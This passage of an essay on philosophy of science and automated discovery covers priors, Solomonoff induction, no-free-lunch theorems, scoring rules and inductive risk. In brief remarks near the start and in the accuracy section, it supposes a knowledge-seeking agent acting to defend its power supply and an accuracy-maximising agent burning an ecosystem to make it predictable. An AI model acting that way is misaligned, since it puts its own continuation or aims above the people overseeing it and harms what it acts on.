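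The knowledge-seeking agent is worrying because it can take any action open to it and keeps going for as long as there is something to find out. Adam's rule also used information and looked several steps ahead, but Adam could choose only from a list of strains and nutrients, so it couldn't act to defend its power supply, and its task ended when one hypothesis was left or the experiments ran out.

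### Learning from other people's data

A system can avoid running experiments by learning only from data others collect. The most obvious drawback is that it can't choose which cases it sees. If the records contain only triples like 8-10-12, a million more such triples will leave all four candidates for Wason's rule as probable as before.

Ai and colleagues proved a result about how much choosing can help:

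tests needed when choosing ≤ ε / (ε + φ) × tests needed at random + a constant

Here ε is the rate of wrong predictions that the user will tolerate, and φ is the minimum share of the remaining hypotheses that each chosen test eliminates, whatever its result. If ε is 1% and φ is 50%, the fraction is about 1/50. If φ is only 0.5%, the minimum in the paper's experiments, the fraction is 2/3. So the advantage depends on whether good tests exist. The comparison also overstates how well passive learning would do in practice, because it draws random tests from the whole range, while real records contain what somebody thought worth recording.

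A passive system also loses some of its ability to identify causes. Suppose that two genes are always active together. The first may switch on the second, the second may switch on the first, or a third gene may switch on both. Watching undisturbed cells for longer may never distinguish these possibilities. Deleting the first gene would help, because the second should then become inactive only if it depended on the first. Sverchkov and Craven note that many networks fit the measurements from undisturbed cells, and the methods they review get around this by interfering with the genes. A passive system can still learn from such experiments if other people have run and published them, but it can't request one that nobody has done.

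A system with no laboratory can't carry out a test, but it can still deduce what each hypothesis predicts, calculate the expected information gain of every test on a list, and print the best one. A person then decides whether to run it, which slows the work. Adam could start 1,000 experiments a day, so a person who approved each one would have less than 90 seconds per experiment, even working around the clock. The person could instead approve a list of permitted experiments beforehand and let the machine choose from it, which is roughly how King's group used their first robot.

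## Weighing evidence: priors and standards of a good theory

After a test, a system has to work out how far the result should change its beliefs. Bayes's rule gives an exact answer, but only if the system already has a prior. Evidence alone can't supply that prior, because the system would have needed an earlier prior to interpret the evidence.

The 2-4-6 machine has so far given each of its four candidates a probability of 1/4. Suppose its designer believes that people who set puzzles usually have a narrow rule in mind. She gives 1/2 to H1 (even numbers rising by two), 1/4 to H2 (any numbers rising by two), and 1/8 each to H3 (any rising numbers) and H4 (any three numbers). This changes the expected information gain of every useful test:

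| Test | Chance of "yes", equal priors | Gain in bits | Chance of "yes", new priors | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3-5 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1-2-9 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 3-2-1 | 1/4 | 0.81 | 1/8 | 0.54 |

Every candidate predicts a definite answer, so a test is most informative when the machine assigns "yes" and "no" equal probability. With equal priors, that test is 1-2-9. With the new priors, the machine already assigns a 75% probability to "no" for 1-2-9, and 1-3-5 becomes the best test.

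Say that the answer to 1-3-5 is "yes", which refutes H1. For H2, Bayes's rule gives:

p(H2 | yes) = p(yes | H2) × p(H2) / p(yes) = 1 × 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2

H3 and H4 rise to 1/4 each. A machine that started with equal priors would now give 1/3 to each of the three survivors. Both machines have the same evidence and have done the arithmetic correctly, but one thinks H2 twice as probable as H3 and the other thinks them equally probable. The reason is easier to see if the rule compares two hypotheses directly:

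p(H2 | E) / p(H3 | E) = [p(E | H2) / p(E | H3)] × [p(H2) / p(H3)]

The evidence affects only the fraction in the first brackets. Both hypotheses predicted the "yes" with certainty, so the fraction is 1 and the old ratio doesn't change.

When a result is more probable under one hypothesis than another, evidence can quickly outweigh a prior. If each result is twice as probable under the first hypothesis, ten results multiply its odds against the second by 1,024. Two scientists who started with very different priors will then nearly agree, unless one of them gave the correct hypothesis a probability of zero.

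The designer's prior is a belief about people who set puzzles, much as a chemist's prior may be a belief about crystals. In Sterkenburg's version of the chemist's case, the chemist accepts Haüy's principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, so one sample of a salt makes her almost certain of the form of all the others.

Equal probabilities still reflect an opinion, because they depend on how somebody divides up the possibilities. H4 gets a probability of 1/4 if the four rules are treated equally, but 1/2 if "order matters" and "order doesn't matter" are treated equally. A designer could also count every complete list of which triples conform as a separate rule and give each list the same probability. That machine would never learn anything about an untested triple, because however many answers it had, half of the remaining lists would have "yes" for the next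 triple and half would have "no". Sterkenburg reports general agreement that no prior is fully neutral, which conflicts with the claim to a neutral prior in LawZero's plan.

### Giving shorter programs more weight

Solomonoff's rule, which he published in 1964, is the most ambitious attempt to find one prior for every problem. It treats all data as a string of 0s and 1s and all hypotheses as programs that print such strings. Imagine feeding coin tosses, as 0s and 1s, into a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The chance that the tosses happen to spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x:

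M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum counts each program p only up to the point where it has printed x. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two short lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones, and is longer because it has to count. The shorter program gets more weight, so another zero seems the better prediction.

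But program lengths depend on the language. A universal machine could have a one-word instruction for "ten zeros, then ones" and need a long program to print zeros forever. After ten zeros, that machine would predict a 1. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. In a language where "grue" is a basic word and "green" needs a definition, "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler hypothesis, and it implies that the next emerald will be blue.

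Defenders of the rule answer with the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, then for machines U and V:

K on U ≤ K on V + c

Here c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) concludes that enough evidence will override any difference due to the choice of language. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states a matching result for probabilities, where the values that two machines give to any string differ by at most a fixed factor.

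With a 100-bit interpreter, the multiple can reach 2^100, or about 10^30. If each observation doubles the ratio, offsetting that multiple takes 100 observations. A doctor with eleven patients has too few, though a particle physicist has far more than 100.

The constant c in the theorem also depends on the choice of both machines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any finite string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference arbitrarily large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger result by Leike and Hutter, that any way of behaving in any environment can be optimal on some universal machine.

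*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of reference machine matters only for short strings, and that any string can be made long by putting existing scientific knowledge before the new data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that the choice matters little once everyone has agreed on a machine. This is reasonable practical advice, since nobody is going to build a computer with a special instruction for "ten zeros, then ones". But people would distrust that computer's predictions because they don't expect the world to work that way, and the theorem doesn't supply that expectation.

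No real machine can use Solomonoff's prior, because it can't be computed. Neth argues that this undermines the defence. Different Solomonoff priors nearly always come to agree as data accumulate, but computable approximations to them don't always do so. A defender can therefore appeal to long-run agreement or to approximations that a machine can run, but not to both. Sterkenburg adds that any working prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's on some universal machine, so telling a designer to approximate the ideal means little more than telling her to include as many hypotheses as she can.

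He also doubts that simplicity explains the ideal's success. The proof that the ideal eventually predicts every computable pattern relies on it giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, and a prior that did this without favouring short programs would succeed too. Simplicity is an epistemic standard here, and whoever picks the programming language decides what counts as simple. The machine can apply that standard without preferring emeralds to be green.

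### No free lunch

If no prior is neutral, perhaps a good enough method could learn from data without one. In the 1990s the researcher David Wolpert proved a theorem that seems to end this hope. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a person who tries to predict each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Someone who always predicts "tasty" has this record:

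| Wrong predictions out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

The average error is one half. There are 128 possible methods, including predicting the opposite of whatever happened the day before, and every one of them has exactly this record. Wolpert's theorem extends the result to programs that learn to sort items into two classes:

*Averaged over all possible learning situations, with equal weight on each, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data.*

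Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often compare several methods on data held back from training and use the one that does best. By his reasoning, they would be equally justified in using the one that does worst.

The conclusion depends on the equal weights. These weights are the same prior that stopped the 2-4-6 machine from learning about untested triples, so the theorem shows that all methods do equally badly in a world where nobody can learn anything. Wolpert argued that anyone who favours an algorithm must first show that the real world differs from that world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must instead justify the equal weights, since he chose them.

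They accept a weaker version that needs no average. For every method that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. Sterkenburg gives a short proof for programs that predict a string of 0s and 1s, based on a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any such program, we can build a string by always adding a symbol to which the program gives a probability of one half or less. The program will never learn the pattern. But a computation generates the string, so some other program predicts the string perfectly.

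Dotan's argument from the theorem, which she means to hold whatever the subject and however able the investigator, has three steps:

1. Without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another.
2. Any other epistemic standard, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and it is hard to find a purely epistemic one.
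3. Non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to fill the gap.

Sterkenburg agrees that data alone never settle the matter, though he thinks Dotan overstates the first step by relying on Wolpert's equal weights. His main objection is that investigators can fill the gap with assumptions about the particular problem. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and his colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. They made this assumption, which the training examples didn't supply, because they thought it was true of images and would therefore help the network read accurately.

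A sceptic may ask what justifies the assumption about images, and what justifies that justification, until the answers run out. Dotan's third step fills this gap with social and ethical values, but they have the same defect. If nothing ultimately justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, then wanting a fairer society doesn't justify it either.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who are responding to Wolpert rather than Dotan, see most standard algorithms as having two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a prior or a set of hypotheses to choose from. Nobody can prove that such an algorithm works well whatever the world is like, but people can prove that it works well relative to its model. For instance, someone whose prior really expresses her beliefs must also believe that Bayes's rule will lead her to the classifier with the fewest expected errors. Another common method picks, from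 a fixed set of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If the set isn't too rich and the examples are a large enough random sample, the classifier it picks will probably be nearly as accurate as the best one in the set.

That guarantee gives designers a reason to keep the set small, even if they don't believe the world is simple. A small set needs fewer examples, but it may not contain a good classifier. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) accepts that simplicity can be justified in this relative sense, though not in an absolute one.

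Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the model still needs defending. But engineers can argue from evidence about whether a feature in one part of an image is likely to recur elsewhere in it, and that question is more manageable than whether nature is uniform.

LeCun's group also made choices that knowledge of images didn't settle, such as the network's starting weights and a measure of error that was easy to optimise. These choices reflect the other sorts of value that Sterkenburg expects in any real algorithm. They are the engineers' values, and they resemble research priorities more than ethical judgments because they are mostly about saving effort and computing time.

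Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also reject Dotan's argument. They cite the yeast robot that King's group built before Adam as an example of science in which only epistemic values affect how hypotheses are made and tested. This is a fair description of how results eliminate hypotheses, but it fits the choice of experiments less well, because the robot chose them partly by the price of nutrients, and saving money is not an epistemic aim.

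### Combining several standards

Scientists rarely defend a theory by stating a prior. They are more likely to call it elegant, or to mention how much it explains. The five canons that Johnson lists are the criteria for a good theory that the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn set out in a 1977 essay:

- Accuracy: what it implies agrees with the results of observation and experiment.
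- Consistency: it doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- Scope: it explains more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

Sterkenburg quotes Kuhn's view that these work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". Two scientists can accept all five and still disagree, because they understand a criterion differently or weigh it differently. When Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes around the sun in 1543, it was not clearly more accurate than the old one, and it conflicted with the physics of the time. Its main attraction was a kind of simplicity, since it used one motion of the Earth to explain why the planets sometimes seem to go backwards.

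A designer who wanted a machine to choose theories by Kuhn's criteria would need a formula for combining them. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that there may be no acceptable formula, at least if each criterion only ranks the theories from best to worst. Suppose that three criteria rank theories A, B and C like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
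| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose a system compares theories two at a time and prefers the one that does better on at least two of three criteria, accuracy, simplicity and scope. If A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope, then each theory loses to another and the rule can't pick a best one.

Majority voting isn't the only possible rule, but the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that all the others have some fault too. His theorem was about combining the rankings of voters, and Okasha replaced the voters with criteria. With three or more theories, no rule always produces a consistent overall ranking and also meets these four conditions:

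1. It works for any set of rankings that the criteria might produce.
2. If every criterion puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
3. Whether A comes above B overall depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
4. No single criterion always decides by itself.

Kuhn thought there were many reasonable ways to combine the criteria, which left scientists room for judgment. If Okasha's use of the theorem is right, there is no reasonable way to combine them.

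Okasha's own way out, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings. If the criteria measure how much better one theory is than another, on scales that somebody can compare, Arrow's result no longer applies. Bayes's rule does this for simplicity and fit with the data. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

−log₂ p(H | E) = −log₂ p(H) − log₂ p(E | H) + log₂ p(E)

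The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most probable. If the prior gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, the first term on the right is the program's length, and the second measures how badly it fits the data. The last term is the same for every hypothesis. So a hypothesis that is one bit longer than its rival is equally probable if it makes the data twice as probable. Whoever chose the prior decided how much better a longer hypothesis must fit the data to be as probable as a shorter one.

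A machine can also give up the fourth condition and let one criterion decide alone. Norelli's system for the Odeen puzzles picks the rule that gets the most tags right, so accuracy is its only criterion. Letting one voter decide every election would be unfair to the other voters, but no one owes fairness to a criterion such as simplicity.

Not all of Kuhn's criteria are reasons to believe a theory. Fruitfulness makes a theory worth pursuing, so it looks more like a research priority. Consistency with accepted theories is an epistemic standard as long as those theories are well supported. The philosopher Helen Longino objected that requiring consistency also protects the flaws in accepted theories, pointing to theories that had obscured gender. For that reason, some feminist philosophers prefer novelty as a criterion.

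Johnson builds on Longino's work and argues that even simplicity can carry social values. Her example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the trials had ignored differences between male and female metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Assuming that everybody has the same metabolism is simple, but treating the male one as standard reflects an old social bias. The assumption could have been rejected on accuracy alone, since it led to wrong doses. But finding the error required comparing women with men, which evidently wasn't a research priority for the people running the trials.

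### Measuring accuracy

That leaves accuracy, the least controversial of Kuhn's criteria. *Against the Truth Norm* describes accuracy-first epistemologists, philosophers who think that all genuine rules of rational belief are efficient ways of being accurate. Many of them hold that a set of beliefs is irrational if some other set would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

Suppose a machine gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and also 0.6 to "no". We can measure its distance from the truth by squaring each error and adding the squares. Whichever answer is right, one error is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, so the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it had given 0.5 to each, the total would have been 0.50 either way. The machine therefore has a reason to make its probabilities add up to 1 that doesn't depend on preferring one answer to the other.

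The calculation needed a way to measure distance from the truth, and there are many. A scoring rule assigns a penalty that depends on the probability q that a forecaster gave to an event and on whether the event happened. Philosophers and statisticians generally want the rule to be proper, which means that a forecaster who thinks the event has probability p expects the lowest penalty by reporting exactly p. Two well-known rules are these:

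- Squared: (1 − q)² if the event happens, and q² if it doesn't.
- Logarithmic: −log₂ q if the event happens, and −log₂(1 − q) if it doesn't.

Under the squared rule, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so it is lowest where q equals p. Using the plain error as the penalty, 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't, isn't proper because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks rain has a probability of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

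The two proper rules treat confident mistakes very differently:

| Probability given to what happened | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 6.64 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The squared and logarithmic rules can therefore differ on which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose four events all happen. The first forecaster gave each a probability of 0.5, and the second gave 0.99 to three of them and 0.01 to the fourth. The squared rule gives totals of 1.00 and 0.98 (lower is better), so the second forecaster did slightly better. Under the logarithmic rule the totals are 4.00 and 6.69, and the first did much better.

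Some reasons for choosing a rule are epistemic. Logarithmic penalties for a series of predictions add up to the penalty for predicting the whole series at once, so one can calculate how much a bad prior can add to the total. Sterkenburg shows that if a system uses Bayes's rule and gives a hypothesis prior probability p, the system's total penalty exceeds that hypothesis's by at most −log₂ p.

In the 2-4-6 example, suppose that H4 is true but the machine gave it a prior probability of only 1/8. The machine can lose at most 3 bits more than one that gave H4 a probability of 1 from the start. If it tries 1-3-5, 1-2-9 and 3-2-1 in turn, it assigns the correct answer a probability of 1/2 each time and loses 1 bit on each test, after which its probability for H4 is 1. With equal priors the limit would have been 2 bits, so the designer's mistaken opinion of people who set puzzles raised the limit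 by one bit.

Other reasons for choosing a rule are not epistemic, because a proper rule can treat the two directions of error unequally. Let q be the reported probability that a patient has a tumour, and take this rule:

- 2(1 − q)³ if there is a tumour
- 3q² − 2q³ if there isn't

This scoring rule is proper, so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. But the penalty for reporting 0.1 when a patient has a tumour is 1.46, compared with 0.97 for reporting 0.9 when the patient doesn't. Choosing this rule can therefore express a judgment that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

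Doubling the logarithmic penalty on one class, as in the second classifier that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, distorts the system's answers, whereas the proper rule only affects which mistakes count most. For example, if the evidence supports a probability of 10%, a system with a doubled penalty for missed tumours does best to report about 18%.

A system with unlimited data and computing time would report the same probabilities under every proper scoring rule. A finite system will get some probabilities wrong, and which ones depends partly on the rule its designers train it on. Sterkenburg says epistemic considerations don't determine which rule to choose, and critics of accuracy-first epistemology say much the same. So values other than accuracy can affect the system's probabilities through its designers' choice of rule.

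Designers also have to decide which questions count towards the score. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* points out that accuracy alone can't justify leaving any truth out of the score. Somebody's research priority has to justify the omission, as it does the choice of question.

The same paper gives a good reason not to pursue accuracy by any means. In its example, a biologist finds an isolated ecosystem that changes unpredictably. If she watches it, she will remain uncertain about much of its future, but if she burns it to ash, nearly everything she believes about it will be true from then on. Burning it would make her beliefs more accurate, yet no sensible standard of inquiry requires her to do it. According to the paper, this is because people can gain true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and inquiry aims only at discovery.

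Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to leave the ecosystem alone, because it could learn little from the ash if the ecosystem burned. An agent that acted to maximise its own accuracy would have a reason to light the fire, because ash is easier to predict, and that would be an outcome preference. Using accuracy only as a standard for judging beliefs involves no such preference, because it only means comparing those beliefs with the world as it is.

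## Accepting or rejecting a hypothesis

Bayes's rule gives a system a probability for each hypothesis, but a doctor has to either prescribe a drug or not, so somebody has to decide whether the probability is high enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision is a moral one, and that scientists can't avoid it.

Rudner wanted an argument that his opponents couldn't dismiss as being about something outside science. They already agreed that people need values to choose a research problem, but replied that this choice comes before the science starts. They agreed that scientists have biases too, but a perfect scientist would ignore them. So Rudner argued from something that even a perfect scientist does:

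1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

One of Rudner's examples is the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient. Another is that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People want to be much surer about the drug. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they hadn't required a higher probability.

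The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The argument is about both that chance and the harm an error would do.

### The threshold for acceptance

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from the usual rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, C1 the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C2 the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

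Expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × C1

Expected cost of rejecting = p × C2

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2. Adding p × C1 to both sides turns this into C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the rule is:

Accept when p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the threshold is 99/100. Suppose that both of Rudner's hypotheses have a probability of 0.95:

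| Hypothesis | C1 | C2 | Threshold | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buckles are sound | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The drug is safe | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.95 |

The manufacturer should accept the buckles and reject the drug, although the evidence is equally strong for both. Using the rule doesn't require putting a price on a life, but somebody has to judge how many times worse it is to accept a false hypothesis than to reject a true one.

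Choosing C1 and C2 is a judgment about stakes, and the formula keeps it separate from the probability, p. A machine can calculate p from the evidence and its prior, take C1 and C2 from a form the user has filled in, and print "accept" or "reject". Even a machine that acts on its answers, like the guardrail in LawZero's plan, can use a threshold that people have set.

### Reporting only a probability

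The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), granted that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample, finds no active virus, and estimates the probability that the whole batch is safe. The hypothesis "this batch is free of active virus" doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. Suppose the probability is 0.95, but a physician requires 0.99 and a vet requires 0.9. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the physician, while rejecting it would lead the vet to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone whose own threshold is lower. The problem is worse for laws of nature, which bear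 on countless decisions with different stakes.

The laboratory can avoid the conflict by reporting 0.95 and leaving the physician and the vet to apply their own thresholds. They, rather than the scientist, then judge how serious an error would be.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives hypotheses their probabilities, and that it doesn't look much like science as people know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

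Rudner had also anticipated the proposal that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. He wrote that a scientist who settles on a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But if they assign a probability to that hypothesis instead, Rudner can raise the same objection about the new probability, and so on indefinitely. Jeffrey considered this one of the most serious objections to his own view, though he didn't think it could save Rudner's.

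The regress seems to stop with a machine. The 2-4-6 machine can calculate that H3 has a probability of 1/3 and print the figure without checking whether that claim has enough support to be accepted, just as a kitchen scale displays the weight of flour without any such check. Rudner assumed that giving H3 a probability involves accepting a further claim about probabilities, but the machine doesn't even need a way to represent such a claim. Dressel similarly argues in *Inductive risk* that the problem doesn't force non-epistemic value judgments on an idealised Bayesian reasoner.

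But people still have to choose the machine's prior and decide whether the program has few enough bugs to use. Jeffrey noticed a similar decision in the work of Rudolf Carnap, who treated the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence as a matter of logic. Calculating such a probability involves no risk of being wrong about the facts, but someone must first choose the formula, which Carnap himself called a practical decision.

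Real machines also have to approximate. Suppose a machine estimates a probability by drawing random samples, and the hypothesis is true in 98 of the first 100. The estimate is 0.98, with a typical error of about 0.014. That is precise enough for a user whose threshold is 0.5, but too rough to tell a user whose threshold is 0.99 whether the true probability exceeds it. Reducing the typical error to 0.0014 would take about 10,000 samples. How many samples the machine should draw therefore depends on the stakes. The designer can fix the number in advance, or the machine can print the error next to the estimate and let the user ask for more samples.

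According to *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, Jeffrey's ideal is achievable only where the choice of method adds little uncertainty of its own and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported figures. The 2-4-6 puzzle meets these conditions, but climate science, according to the same paper, does not.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends a revised version for scientists who advise governments. The revision partly relies on a distinction between private and public decisions. A scientist may have a degree of confidence without making a decision, but telling a minister about it involves one. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether a machine prints "0.953", "about 95%" or "very likely", though that person can be the machine's designer.

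### Accepting without acting

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both Jeffrey's proposal and Rudner's conclusion. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so for purely epistemic reasons. Audi sets out two parts of Levi's case in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982).

One reply is that accepting a hypothesis isn't the same as acting on it. The threshold formula gives a good reason to think so. Suppose a walker finds a mushroom with a 5% chance of being poisonous. If she treats a safe mushroom as poisonous, she loses a side dish, but if she treats a poisonous one as safe, she might die. The threshold for "this mushroom is poisonous" is therefore close to zero, and she should leave it alone. She then acts as if it were poisonous without believing that it is. Audi gives the reverse case, in which a scientist accepts that a drug is harmless but keeps testing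 it and meanwhile opposes putting it into general use.

Levi agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires some minimum probability, but he denied that the investigator's own preferences have to set it. The rules of inference that a scientist is already committed to might set it instead. In 1960 he left open whether those rules fix the same minimum for everyone. Audi concedes that adopting such a rule is a kind of evaluation, but points out that Rudner never showed that the evaluation had to be moral.

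Such a rule still has to trade one kind of mistake against another, even if nothing practical depends on it. For example, the stricter version of Norelli's puzzle-solving system, which could answer "unknown", gave about 250 fewer wrong answers than the ordinary version, but also about 19 fewer correct ones. Most people would prefer the stricter version, but a designer who counted only correct answers would not. Choosing between them is a stakes judgment, although only knowledge is at stake, and the system didn't make it, because Norelli wrote both versions.

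Accepting whatever passes a fixed threshold also leads to contradictions. Audi describes a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and a rule to accept anything with a probability of at least 0.999. Under this rule, a scientist would accept that each ticket will lose, although one of them is certain to win. A machine that keeps the probabilities avoids the contradiction because it gives each ticket a 0.999 chance of losing and gives zero probability to all of them losing. People may need to accept things outright because they can't keep track of thousands of probabilities, but that is much less of a problem for a computer.

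### Choices made before the final result

Jeffrey's laboratory reports a probability at the end of its work. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that by then scientists have already taken risks that the report's readers never hear about. Her cases come from research on whether dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants, cause cancer.

To test whether dioxins cause cancer, toxicologists give rats different doses and compare their tumours with those of undosed rats. They count a difference as real only if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and they have to choose how rarely. With a stricter standard they miss more real effects, which makes dioxins look safer than they are and leads to weak regulation, but with a laxer one they raise more false alarms, and industry pays for unnecessary regulation. Using more rats would reduce both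 kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

Classifying the data involves risk too. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that regulators later used to set limits for dioxins. It included slides of liver tissue from female rats, which a pathologist has to examine for tumours. Another pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three readings gave three different sets of tumour counts. The seven pathologists couldn't agree among themselves, so they voted. After their reading, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

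A pathologist will miss some cancers by calling every borderline growth harmless, or report some that aren't there by calling every one malignant. Hiding which rats got which dose would normally keep pathologists from knowing how such mistakes would affect regulation. It couldn't in the study Douglas discusses, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats. The pathologists could therefore foresee whether their mistakes would make regulation stricter or looser, and Douglas concludes that they should have taken the consequences into account.

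The three readings are good evidence that the slides were ambiguous, but not that anybody's values changed the counts, since pathologists had also adopted a new classification system in the meantime. Douglas's claim doesn't depend on whether values changed the counts, because it is about what scientists ought to do. She wants them to weigh the two kinds of error when the slide leaves them unsure, but not to let an outcome preference decide, as they would if they saw tumours because they would like dioxins to be dangerous.

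A machine could extend Jeffrey's proposal to the slides. It could give a probability that each growth is malignant, instead of a label, and use that probability in the final estimate. Ten borderline growths at 0.5 each would then add five expected tumours to the total, rather than zero or ten. This answers Douglas's point about labels, but only if the probabilities are sound. A program normally learns to read slides from examples that pathologists have labelled. If they called borderline growths harmless, the program's probabilities will be too low and will reflect the pathologists' judgment about the stakes, even though the program has no information about those stakes.

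Douglas finds the same problem in interpreting the results. At the lowest dose, the rats had no significant increase in tumours. Some toxicologists take this to mean that dioxins are harmless below a certain dose. Others reply that the study could not have detected an extra 1% of rats developing tumours, because with 50 rats per dose that would be half a rat. A Bayesian machine could keep both interpretations and give each a probability, but someone would have to supply the prior probabilities.

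### Hedging

Some think scientists can avoid a flat yes or no without needing exact probabilities. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, lists the philosopher Gregor Betz among those who deny that scientists must accept a hypothesis without qualification. In the dioxin case, Betz would have them report the results under each reading of the slides, each model and several standards of significance. If they know too little for that, they can report what is possible, or simply say how little they know.

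Betz thinks that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the facts everyone takes for granted when making decisions, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. These facts could be wrong in principle, but no sensible person plans for that. Weakening claims this way gives him an answer to Rudner's regress. "The risk is 3%" may be doubtful, but "three readings of the slides gave different counts" is about as safe as the claim about Africa. He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance to its authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the poorest state, they should simply describe how little anyone understands, and they should give a full probability distribution only in the best.

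Douglas argued in a 2009 book that dismissing any remaining doubt as unimportant is always a moral judgment. Perhaps it is, but if the doubt is as remote as the one about Africa, practically every user would make the same judgment, so it hardly matters who makes it. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, raises a more serious objection, that the panel still has to translate the claims in its reports for its readers. Hedging can also make a claim useless. "Low doses of dioxins may or may not cause cancer" can't be wrong, but it doesn't help a regulator. One could always add more qualifications, so somebody has to choose which ones are worth a busy reader's time.

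A computer can help by giving a short answer first and the assumptions on request. But many users will read only the short answer, so what the designer leaves out of it matters a great deal.

### Guessing in language models

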